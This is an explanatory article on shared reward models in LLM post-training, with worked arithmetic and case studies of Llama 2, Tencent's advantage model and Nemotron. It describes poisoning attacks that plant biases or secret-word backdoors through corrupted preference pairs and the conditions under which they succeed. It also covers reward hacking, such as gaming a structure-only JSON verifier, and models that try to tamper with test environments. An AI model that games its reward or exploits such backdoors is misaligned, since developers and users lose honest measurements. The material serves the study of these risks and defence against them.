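# One Reward Model Used as Training Signal, Data Filter and Evaluation Metric

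## What a reward model is and how it can be poisoned

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Training a chatbot takes far more ratings than people can provide, so developers fit a reward model to the human comparisons they have and use its scores for the remaining ratings. The practice developed as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score better. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing an action in a situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer.

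A reward model can do three jobs for a policy. As a data filter, it selects which of the policy's sampled answers go into a fine-tuning set. As a training signal, it supplies the score that reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise. As an evaluation metric, it scores the finished policy's answers, and the developer uses the average to measure quality. Some pipelines use one model, called a shared reward model, for all three jobs. If somebody has tampered with that model, the same error enters the fine-tuning data, grows during reinforcement learning and then raises the policy's evaluation score.

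### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer is better. Comparisons are useful for questions that have no single correct answer. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can't mark either poem correct but can still choose the one they prefer.

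To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small output layer that produces a single number in place of the next word. Call that number r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. The standard way to connect scores with labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that one item beats another. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, it reads

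P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then minimizes the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

If both answers score the same, the formula gives the preferred one a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by one point, its chance is 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore adjusts the scores to agree with the labels as often, and by as wide a margin, as possible.

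Quality appears nowhere in that loss. Only the labels do, and whoever controls some of the labels controls some of the scores.

The loss also depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the same mathematics that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, that more data of the same kind does not settle which one is right, and that a feature that merely accompanies good answers can be indistinguishable from one that makes them good.

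An LLM judge does similar work without this training. It is an ordinary language model prompted to grade answers, often against a written rubric. It can do any of the three jobs, and many developers use one instead of people to label preference pairs. Lambert notes that LLM judges still tend to score lower than trained reward models on reward model benchmarks.

### From scores to behavior

The simplest use of a reward model's score is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the policy. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the kept answers, though several papers treat the two names as synonyms. Lambert reports that successful versions of rejection sampling have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

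Reinforcement learning works in smaller steps and repeats them many times. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers that score better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward still to come at each point in the answer. It also limits each update. Once a word's probability has risen or fallen by a set margin, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses a similar limit but not the additional network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers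 score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the update makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the middle two about the same.

Both algorithms can also use rewards that don't come from a reward model, such as the output of a program that checks the final answer to a math problem. An attacker who corrupts preference pairs can't affect such a reward, so the danger is in tasks where only a learned score is available.

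Left alone, reinforcement learning can drag a policy a long way from the fluent model it started as. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that charges the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. Write π for the policy and π₀ for a frozen copy of the starting model. The objective becomes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] over the answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows when the policy favors answers the starting model would rarely have given. The constant β sets the price. This objective has a known exact solution, which Lamparth and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

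π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^( r(x, y) / β ).

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its score. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the size of a bias matters only relative to β, the strength of the penalty. According to Lambert, many developers who train models for reasoning have switched the penalty off.

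### Poisoning the comparisons

Data poisoning means adding malicious examples to a training dataset to change how the resulting model behaves. A reward model is trained on preference pairs, which an outsider could corrupt in more than one way. One is through annotators. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a well-known data collection effort let annotators discuss anything they liked with the model, which gave malicious annotators an opportunity to poison the data. They called the feasibility of such attacks unclear. An outsider could also poison public datasets, which many developers download because good comparisons are expensive to collect. Experiments have since shown that corrupting a small share of the pairs can be enough to change the reward model's behavior.

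The attacker gives the reward model a planted bias, a preference it would not otherwise have for some feature of answers. This bias comes in two forms.

One form of poisoning acts on every prompt. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added pairs to two public datasets in which the winning answer mentioned a chosen subject, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a favorable or hostile tone. It measured how often the poisoned reward model ranked such answers above others, and how often the policy then wrote them. *RLHFPoison* (2023) had introduced an earlier attack, *RankPoison*, which flipped the labels on selected pairs so that longer answers won. The policy's replies grew longer as a result.

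In the other form, the model gives the attacker's output when the prompt contains a particular pattern, called a trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, call this a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, built one into reward models by adding a secret word to some prompts in a public dataset of harmlessness comparisons and reversing the labels on those pairs. They then measured accuracy as how often the reward model scored the harmless answer above the harmful one. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained the secret word but held up otherwise, even when a tenth of the training pairs were corrupt.

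A trigger makes a bias very hard to find, because an ordinary test set will not contain the trigger. It also limits the damage the bias can do during training. The reward model misjudges only prompts that carry the trigger, so the policy learns the behavior only if such prompts also appear in training, as Rando and Tramèr assumed they would. A bias without a trigger affects the filtering, the reward and the final score on ordinary prompts, which makes it the more natural worry for a shared reward model. It is also easier to catch in principle, because the feature is visible to anyone who thinks to count it.

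### Flaws that nobody planted

Reward models have biases even when no one has attacked them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the top-ranked model on a standard benchmark, and found problems with length, overconfidence, flattery of the user, the order of answers and the writing style of particular language models. When a correct answer opened with an admission of doubt, accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. An older model rewarded padding, as the literature would predict. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the data to remove that fault, penalized length instead, and even scored short wrong answers above long correct ones.

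A reward model can inherit flaws from the language model it is built on, so clean preference data does not guarantee a clean reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built on different language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The difference between the two families reappeared when the team trained its own reward models with identical data and settings.

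Once training starts, the origin of a bias does not matter. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but one has a feature that earns it b extra points. By the formula above, the exact optimum makes that answer e^(b/β) times as likely as the other, whether b came from an attacker, a careless annotator or the base model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how optimization turns length from a statistical accident in the preference data into a reliable way to raise the score without improving the answer. Baumgärtner and colleagues classify their own attack as the same kind of shortcut, but planted deliberately.

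That connection makes an older body of work relevant to poisoning, although the failures it describes occur without an attacker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tracked what happens as a policy moves further from its starting point to raise a reward model's score, under both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. It measured quality with a reference judge, which many papers call the gold judge, a scorer kept out of the policy's training. Past some point, the reward model's score kept rising while the reference judge's score fell. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounted for how much preference data the reward model had learned from, and again found that true performance could level off or decline beyond a certain budget.

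An attacker who poisons a reward model can choose which feature it rewards. Researchers know to check for length and flattery because they have often seen reward models favor them, but they may not think to check for a planted preference for one company's name.

### A model for the arithmetic

A very small model is enough to follow a planted bias through all three jobs. Let the score of an answer be

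r = q + b·f.

Here q is the answer's true quality, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the untrained policy's answers. The variable f is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 otherwise, and b is the bonus, set to 1. The untrained policy shows the feature in 5% of its answers, independently of quality. All these values are invented for illustration.

This form has some support from Lamparth and colleagues, who split a reward model's score in much the same way, into a weighted sum of features plus a remainder. They warn that the weights depend on which answers one measures them on. Real biases can also be messier than a fixed bonus. Fein and colleagues could largely remove the length bias by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal activations, but the same method did not work as well for flattery or style. The small model also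 assumes that scores are perfect apart from the bonus, so anything that goes wrong in the arithmetic is due to the bonus. For a bias with a trigger, b would be 0 on every prompt without the trigger.

A bonus of 1 has a large effect on a single answer but changes few rankings across the untrained policy's output. It raises an answer of middling quality to a score higher than 84% of other answers. If the scores are read as Bradley–Terry scores, it gives an answer with the feature a 73% chance of beating an equally good answer without it. But in 90.5% of randomly drawn pairs, both answers have the feature or neither does, and the scores rank them correctly. In the remaining 9.5%, the bonus reverses the order about a quarter of the time, when the answer without the feature is better by less than one point. The poisoned reward model therefore still ranks 97.5% of random pairs correctly. Rando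 and Tramèr's unpoisoned reward model agreed with the human labels on 73% of its test pairs, so an extra error of 2.5 points would be easy to mistake for noise.

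## Pipelines that give one model all three jobs

The best-documented example of a shared reward model comes from Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot that Meta released in 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes its training in enough detail to show how the reward model was used for each job.

Meta actually had two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model struggles to score both. Annotators compared about 1.4 million pairs of answers in 14 weekly batches. As the data grew, Meta trained better reward models and used them to train the next version of the chatbot, from RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. "The same reward model" therefore refers here to successive versions of a model with different weights.

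Retraining would not necessarily remove a planted bias. Meta used about 1.5 million comparisons from seven public datasets in addition to its own, and it kept training both reward models partly on public data after its own collection had grown large. Poisoned pairs in those datasets could have reached successive generations of reward models.

### Llama 2, stage by stage

Meta began with filtering. The largest version of the chatbot, with 70 billion parameters, wrote several answers to each prompt. Meta's best reward model at the time scored them, and the top-scoring answer went into the fine-tuning set. Meta also fine-tuned the smaller chatbots on these answers, so the reward model's scores affected models that had written none of the candidates.

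Through V3, each round used only answers from the previous version. V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines, so Meta brought back the top answers from all earlier rounds. That fixed the problem, but it also created another way for a reward model's bias to persist, since answers that an old reward model had scored highly could stay in the data after a new one replaced it.

Touvron and colleagues illustrate the benefit of this step by plotting the highest and median reward among N sampled answers. They treat the gap between them as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. Both values are scores from the reward model. In the small model from the previous section, some of that gap would come from the bonus for the planted feature.

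Meta used only rejection sampling until V4, then added reinforcement learning by running PPO on the rejection-sampled model. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. Meta added a KL penalty, with β set to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

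The reward models also helped decide which policies to keep. In each round Meta trained several variants with different settings and chose among them by looking first at scores from its latest reward models, "to save costs and increase iteration speed". Human raters checked the major versions later, after the reward models had narrowed the choice. A variant that happened to produce more of a planted feature would have had a better chance of being selected.

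### What Meta did to check the scores

Touvron and colleagues knew the risk and cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As a first check, they had three annotators rate each answer in a set on a seven-point scale. Average reward rose with the human rating, and they concluded that the reward scores were well calibrated overall.

This is good evidence that the reward models tracked quality in general, but it would be weak evidence against a rare planted bias. In the small model, 5% of answers get a bonus of 1, which raises the average score by only 0.05 at every level of quality. On a plot of average score against human rating, the line would keep its shape and move up too little for anyone to notice.

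Meta also scored its policies with a second, more general reward model, trained on a range of public comparison datasets. If the main reward models' scores had kept climbing while the general model's fell, that would have been a warning. Touvron and colleagues saw no such divergence, and they suggest that regular retraining may have helped prevent it. But the main reward models were also trained partly on public datasets. If an attacker had poisoned data used to train both the main and general models, their scores could have risen together.

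In the last routine check, human annotators compared the new chatbot with the previous one. Meta sampled answers from both when it collected the next batch of comparisons, so the check used fresh prompts at no extra cost. This would catch many failures that a reward model misses, but it offers less protection against malicious annotators, who would be supplying both the training data and the evaluation.

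### Three verdicts against ChatGPT

Touvron and colleagues compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT using three kinds of judge: their own reward models, OpenAI's GPT-4, and human raters.

| Judge | Version of Llama 2-Chat | Prompts | Result against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | After RLHF-V3 | 1,586 for safety, 584 for helpfulness | Above 50% on both |
| GPT-4 | Latest | The same | Above 60% |
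| Human raters | Final 70B model | About 4,000 for helpfulness | 36% wins, 31.5% ties |

Meta's reward models favored Llama 2-Chat more than GPT-4 did, even though their 50% figure is lower than GPT-4's 60%. The 50% is a threshold that the chatbot had passed by V3, while the 60% is for the latest version. Touvron and colleagues write that Llama 2-Chat's lead was less pronounced when GPT-4 judged, as they had expected, and they caution that their own reward models may favor their chatbot.

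The human result is harder to compare because raters could declare a tie, and did so almost a third of the time. Touvron and colleagues leave ties out of a summary chart of GPT-4's verdicts. Doing the same for the human verdicts, which were 36% wins and 32.5% losses, gives a win rate of about 53%. The human evaluation also used different prompts, with no coding or reasoning problems, and asked raters a single question that covered helpfulness, safety and honesty together.

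Meta gave ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat the same system prompt, a set of standing instructions about being helpful and safe. When Meta left the prompt out for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. Raters agreed least when two chatbots were closely matched, as these were.

The results were most favorable when scored by the reward models and probably least favorable when judged by the human raters. Inflation of the policy's reward during training would produce this order, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of the prompts, the ties and the instructions.

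### A second case, with a divergence

Two months after Llama 2, Peng, Song and colleagues at Tencent published another pipeline with a shared reward model in *Stabilizing RLHF Through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023). They designed it to prevent two common failures, reward hacking and the loss of skills learned earlier. Their reward model, which they call an advantage model, estimates how much better an answer is than the policy's expected answer to the same prompt. Training keeps its scores within a set range so that, for example, coding answers don't score systematically higher than answers to factual questions.

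The advantage model did all three jobs. To preserve old skills, Peng and colleagues grouped the training prompts by meaning and kept the highest-scoring answers in each group. They trained the policy on those answers with ordinary fine-tuning while using PPO to raise its score from the same advantage model. The learning curves also came from the advantage model's scores, on 2,623 test prompts. The filter had little influence here because the fine-tuning term had a weight of only 0.01 in the training objective.

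Peng and colleagues tested how many groups to use by comparing only test-set rewards from the shared scorer. They found differences of roughly 0.05 points and concluded that the method was robust to the number of groups. The experiment could not have revealed any bias in the advantage model.

The main results also use GPT-4 as a judge, and its verdicts diverged from the reward scores. When an ordinary reward model supplied the training signal, the policy's reward on the test prompts rose while its win rate according to GPT-4 fell. On a separate set of 1,704 examples meant to detect forgotten skills, GPT-4 rated this policy better than the starting model in 16.9% of cases and worse in 29.3%. The policy trained with the advantage model and rehearsal did better on that set, with 10.3% wins, 8.0% losses and ties for the rest.

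No attacker was involved, and GPT-4 has biases of its own. Still, the experiment is a useful contrast to Meta's experience, because the reward curve on new prompts looked healthy while an outside judge scored the run as getting worse.

### Who does which job in recent reports

Newer pipelines have more parts, and the clearest recent accounts are NVIDIA's reports on its open Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes separate tools for most jobs. NVIDIA filtered fine-tuning data with programs that check answers, a compiler for formal proofs, and LLM judges. For reinforcement learning on open-ended prompts, it used a generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. For the final evaluation, it used public benchmarks, including Arena-Hard-V2, which requires an LLM judge. NVIDIA used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as that judge.

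*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a larger model in the same family. NVIDIA had used the generative reward model in a separate stage of the smaller model's training. For Super, it used the reward model throughout the main reinforcement learning stage, alongside rewards from 21 training environments, and again in a final stage devoted to it.

| Pipeline | Filters training data | Supplies the reward | Scores the policy | Left unsaid |
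|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat (Touvron and colleagues) | Best current reward model | Helpfulness and safety reward models | Latest reward models, with a general reward model, GPT-4 and people as checks | Which scorer decided when to stop PPO |
| Advantage model (Peng and colleagues) | Advantage model | Advantage model | Advantage model and GPT-4 | How human raters would judge the policy |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Checking programs and LLM judges | Checking programs, LLM judges and a generative reward model | Public benchmarks, one with GPT-4.1 as judge | Which model judged the tool-use conversations; how NVIDIA chose its "best" checkpoint during training |
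| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Checking programs and LLM judges | Checking programs, rubrics and a generative reward model | Public benchmarks | Which models judged the training data |

Full reuse appears only in the two pipelines from 2023. Four pipelines, two of them from one company, are too few to support an estimate for the industry. The gaps in the last column matter too, because developers usually report how they evaluated a finished model but not how they made smaller choices along the way, such as when to stop a run or which checkpoint to continue from. An internal score that takes little effort to compute is most tempting for those choices, and Meta is unusual in having reported that it used one.

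Trained reward models still act as filters in smaller projects. *Helios* (2025), on a language model for the energy sector, describes a reward model that ranks sampled answers for rejection sampling. *C2* (2026) presents a reward model that writes a rubric before it judges. In one experiment, it picked the best of eight answers to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned a small model on those picks. That model beat one trained on a rival reward model's picks by about two points on each of two public benchmarks. Neither reward model produced the benchmark scores, so this is better evidence of improvement than a higher reward from either one would have been.

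### Shared ancestors

NVIDIA's reports give the scorers different names, but several of them are related. The company built Nano's generative reward model from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open model from Alibaba. The same Qwen model generated some of the chat answers used to fine-tune Nano. It also generated questions for a reinforcement learning environment on long documents, where another model from the same release judged the answers.

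NVIDIA also built the reward model for Super from that Qwen model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a third model, whose reward model was trained from the same Qwen model in a similar way, using Nano's preference data. The three policies therefore learned from closely related reward models. Given the inheritance that Christian and colleagues found, a quirk of the Qwen model could have reached all three policies even if no one had poisoned the preference data.

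NVIDIA found something of this kind while auditing synthetic data for Nano. Some of the models generating the data occasionally produced reasoning and answers that aligned with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. The report does not identify those models. NVIDIA removed the examples by searching for phrases such as "our nation" and "our values". This is a sensible way to clean a dataset, and it worked because somebody had read the data and knew what to search for, but it does not correct a reward model that might share the same leaning.

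Other developers have let the policy grade its own answers to open-ended prompts. The filter, reward model and policy can then have the same weights, rather than only being derived from the same earlier model.

### Checking programs and rubrics

For math, code and other tasks with checkable answers, many developers have replaced the learned reward model with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects an answer. This removes the risk from poisoned preference pairs, but developers still use one scorer for several jobs.

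*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) used a verifier to filter fine-tuning data for models that answer questions about weather data. An answer entered the fine-tuning set only if it earned full credit and the model had called the required tool. The pipeline could then apply reinforcement learning to the same kind of verifiable question. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) used one set of verifiers both to give a reward of 1 or 0 during training and to measure accuracy on 512 test tasks. The team kept test prompts out of training, which guards against memorized answers but not against a flaw in the verifier.

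Such flaws can be ordinary. One of Nano's training environments asks for a summary of a document in JSON, a structured data format. The verifier rewards an answer that matches the required structure. For simplicity, NVIDIA chose not to reward the content. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* draws its tasks from the same NVIDIA collection, including the JSON tasks. If its verifier follows the same rule, a policy could fill the right fields with nonsense and get full scores in both training and testing.

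Rubrics fall between a strict verifier and a general impression of quality. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a reward for tool use that equals the share of required criteria the model has met, minus deductions. A model that tries to reach the software behind its test environment, or to inject instructions, gets −0.25 regardless of what else it has achieved. The training used no KL penalty, so the criteria and deductions had to provide most of the constraint on the policy.

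People can read a written rubric, which is a clear advantage over a learned score. A criterion that rewarded praise of one company would look odd to a reader. But many rubrics need an LLM judge to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and a bias in that judge can be as hard to see as a bias in a reward model.

### Why developers reuse a scorer

The first reason to reuse a scorer is that scoring takes a lot of time and compute, even with automatic judges. With 16 answers to a prompt, comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. NVIDIA considered that prohibitive for Nano, so it arranged the answers in a ring and compared each one only with its neighbors, which took 16 comparisons. More careful scoring can take longer still. The rubric-writing model in *C2* took 2.3 to 2.4 times as long per judgment as the reward model it outperformed. A team that already has one good scorer built and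 running has an obvious reason to use it wherever it fits.

Using one model also keeps the three stages consistent. If the filter favors short answers and the reward favors long ones, reinforcement learning undoes some of what fine-tuning taught the policy. If a different model then scores the result, it is harder to tell whether training failed or optimized for a different target. With one scorer, a developer can at least see whether optimization is working.

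Accuracy is another reason to give a reward model all three jobs rather than hand any of them to a less accurate scorer. Touvron and colleagues tested how well different scorers predicted their annotators' choices. On helpfulness comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model was right 63.2% of the time and GPT-4 58.6%. On safety comparisons, Meta's safety reward model was right 64.5% of the time and GPT-4 58.1%. Many of these pairs were close calls. When annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, the helpfulness model was right 80.7% of the time and the safety model 94.3%.

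The test favored Meta's models, which partly explains the result. Unlike GPT-4, they were trained on data from the same annotation program as the test comparisons, so they could do well by learning those annotators' habits, including any bad ones.

The jobs also call for different strengths. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, makes this point about training and filtering. A filter with plenty of candidates only needs to keep those above a threshold, but reinforcement learning needs scores that rank answers correctly and spread them out. If a harsh evaluator gives every answer in a group the same low score, GRPO has no differences to use, so the policy learns nothing from that group, even if every answer deserved a low score.

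By the end of training, the policy has been trained for thousands of steps to produce answers that its reward model scores highly, including some that deserve lower scores. A less accurate judge with different faults may be better for evaluation, because the policy has not been trained on that judge's mistakes.

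## The reward model as data filter

When a reward model filters data, the fine-tuning examples it selects don't include scores. A bias planted in the reward model still reaches the policy, because the feature it favors appears more often in those examples than in the policy's earlier outputs.

### Where the feature collects

In the small model from the opening section, the reward model ranks 97.5% of random pairs correctly. But a filter keeps only the highest-scoring answers, and answers with the bonus are overrepresented among them. The odds that an answer with score r has the feature are the original odds multiplied by e^(r − 1/2), the ratio of two bell curves one point apart. The feature therefore appears in 5% of answers that score 0.5, 28% of those that score 2.5 and 51% of those that score 3.5.

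Suppose the developer keeps every answer with a score above 1.5. An ordinary answer needs a quality above 1.5 to pass, and 6.68% of them have it. An answer with the feature needs only 0.5, and 30.85% of them have that. So

share of answers kept = 0.95 × 0.0668 + 0.05 × 0.3085 = 0.0789,

share of kept answers with the feature = 0.05 × 0.3085 / 0.0789 = 19.6%.

The filter keeps about 7.9% of the samples, and the feature's share rises from 5% to 19.6%.

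The filter also does its proper job. The kept answers have an average quality of 1.78, compared with 0 for the policy's answers as a whole. An unbiased filter that kept the same number would have reached 1.86, so the bias costs 0.08 points of quality and roughly quadruples the feature. Someone reading the kept answers would rightly conclude that they were much better than the rest. (The reward model's own average for them is 1.98, an early sign of how a filter's score flatters the system trained on its choices.)

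A developer who doubted the data might tighten the cut-off, which would make the bias worse. At a cut-off of 2.5, the filter keeps 0.9% of the samples, and 36% of those have the feature.

Repeating the process compounds the effect. Each round multiplies the feature's odds by 4.6 if the fine-tuned policy reproduces the feature at the rate in its training data, quality is again independent of the feature, and the developer raises the cut-off in step with the policy's improvement. Over three rounds, the feature's share then rises from 5% to 19.6%, 53% and 84%. These assumptions favor the feature's spread, since a real policy might learn that answers with the feature are slightly worse.

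### What selection cannot do

Best-of-N selection keeps one answer per prompt, however good or bad the batch. It can return an answer with the feature only if at least one of the N candidates has it. If each candidate has it with probability p, independently of the others, all N lack it with probability (1 − p)^N. Whatever the size of the bonus, then,

share of selected answers with the feature ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N.

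With N = 32, the limit is about 81% for p = 5% and about 3% for p = 0.1%. Some prompts elicit a feature more often than others, but the formula still gives an upper limit when p is the average rate, because uneven rates can only lower the result.

Only a very large bonus would reach the limit. With a bonus of 1, best-of-32 selection in the small model picks an answer with the feature a little under a quarter of the time.

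In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran an experiment that allows a check against real samples. They trained a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", trained a reward model on comparisons of that policy's answers, and used the reward model for best-of-N selection.

| Candidates per prompt | Selected answers containing "AI" | Limit from the formula |
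|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | Almost 100% |

The measured shares are below the limit but follow it fairly closely, as expected if the scorer strongly favors the word or whatever accompanies it.

A filter can only make outputs more common if the policy already produces them. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns of the same limit on desired behavior: a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it by sampling many answers and choosing the best. This limit protects against a preference planted in the reward model for something the policy almost never writes, such as the name of an obscure company.

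Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, prove a general version. In their setting, users choose among a model's outputs, the developer trains the next model on the choices, and a fraction φ of the users are malicious. Honest users choose an output with probability proportional to e^r, where r is their reward for it, and malicious users do the same with a different reward s. With very many candidates per choice, and a new model that reproduces the chosen data exactly, the probability of output x in the next round is

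p′(x) = p(x) · [ (1 − φ) · e^(r(x)) / avg(e^r) + φ · e^(s(x)) / avg(e^s) ].

Everything in the square brackets is a multiplier. If p(x) is zero, it stays zero however many malicious users there are.

The same formula applies when a poisoned reward model is the only filter. An answer with the feature gains a factor of e^b per round over an equally good answer without it, or e^(tb) after t rounds. The KL-penalized optimum from the opening section gives e^(b/β), so t rounds of filtering have the same effect as reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. A few rounds therefore have a small effect compared with Meta's β of 0.01 for the smaller Llama 2-Chat models, which would correspond to 100 rounds.

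Developers sometimes mix real data into each round of training to keep a model from drifting. Wei and Zhang find that this is not enough to defend against malicious users whose reward is opposed to that of honest users.

This limit protects a model only when it is trained on its own candidates. Meta, however, fine-tuned its smaller Llama 2 chatbots on answers from the largest one. A student model trained this way can pick up a behavior it has never shown if its teacher shows that behavior and the filter lets it through.

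### Three rounds with a poisoned reward model

The fullest experiment on a poisoned filter is still *Best-of-Venom*, a 2024 attack that planted favorable or hostile mentions of chosen entities. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned SHP, which has about 349,000 comparisons derived from votes on Reddit answers, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 44,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. They tested six entities (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) in two tones on each dataset, for a total of 24 settings, each with its own reward model and policy.

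The added pairs came to 1% of the comparisons in SHP and 4.6% in HH-RLHF. In each setting, the team put the 11-billion-parameter policy through three rounds of rejection sampling, in which the poisoned reward model selected the best of 32 answers to each prompt.

Ordinary testing would not have caught the poisoned reward models. On clean pairs from HH-RLHF, they agreed with the human labels 71.8% of the time on average, the same as an unpoisoned model. On SHP, they agreed 72.7% of the time and the unpoisoned model 72.6%. But given a reply with the planted mention and the reply that people had originally preferred, the poisoned models chose the one with the mention 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset and tone. The unpoisoned model did so 22% of the time on HH-RLHF and 65% on SHP. The SHP rate may be higher because a language model wrote the replies with the mention, while Reddit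 users wrote the others.

The planted preference also extended to related names. When the team replaced each entity with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola, the poisoned models still preferred the altered reply 64% of the time on HH-RLHF and 75% on SHP.

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of top-ranked answers with the wanted mention rose over the rounds and ended at 10% or more. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks worked. Some of the trajectories look very different from one another:

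| Entity, tone and dataset | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees, positive, HH-RLHF | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Antifa, negative, HH-RLHF | 1.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% | 55.7% |
| Pfizer, negative, SHP | 9.7% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Coca Cola, positive, SHP | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Shell, negative, SHP | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

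These are shares of the highest-scoring answers, so even the first column includes one pass of selection.

Positive mentions were the most common. On HH-RLHF, all six positive attacks ended above 99%, so the policy praised the entity in reply to nearly every prompt, relevant or not. On SHP, three ended above 95%, and Shell ended at 93.4%, or 95.2% counting mentions in any tone. No negative attack came close to these rates, and five of the twelve ended at 3% or less.

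The team looked for thresholds that would predict success and found that every attack worked if the fine-tuned policy started out producing the wanted mention more than 5.3% of the time. For an attack to work, the reward model also had to prefer the planted mention over the original reply at least 82.8% of the time. The one exception was negative mentions of Coca Cola on HH-RLHF, which reached 11.2% with a reward model that preferred the planted mention 71.4% of the time.

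Neither number cleanly separates the attacks that succeeded from those that failed. The 5.3% is the highest starting rate among the six failures, but six attacks succeeded from lower rates. Positive mentions of refugees on HH-RLHF, for example, started at 3.1% and took over the policy's answers completely. Three of the six failures had reward models above 82.8%. For positive mentions of Coca Cola on SHP, the reward model preferred the planted mention 94.0% of the time, but the share in the policy's answers rose only from 3.2% to 6.1%.

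That case is hard to explain because the refugees attack had a similar starting rate and a reward model at 95.4%. One possible reason is that the preference test used fluent, purpose-written replies, while the filter had to score the policy's own mentions, which were probably clumsier. Another is that outscoring one reply is easier than outscoring 31. If good answers to Reddit questions vary widely in score, a bonus large enough to win most pairs may still be too small to beat the best of a large batch. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

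A more serious problem is that the experiment does not isolate the filter's effect. Baumgärtner and colleagues had also put answers with the wanted mention into the policy's initial fine-tuning data, so the policy learned to write the mentions before the reward model selected any. These answers made up 5.1% of the examples for SHP and 2.3% for HH-RLHF. By the arithmetic above, this head start could matter a great deal. If an unpoisoned policy mentioned Pfizer in one answer in a thousand, a single round of best-of-32 selection could raise the share to about 3% at most. Several rounds could raise it much further, but the reward model would have to prefer the mentions strongly in each round to make up for the low start.

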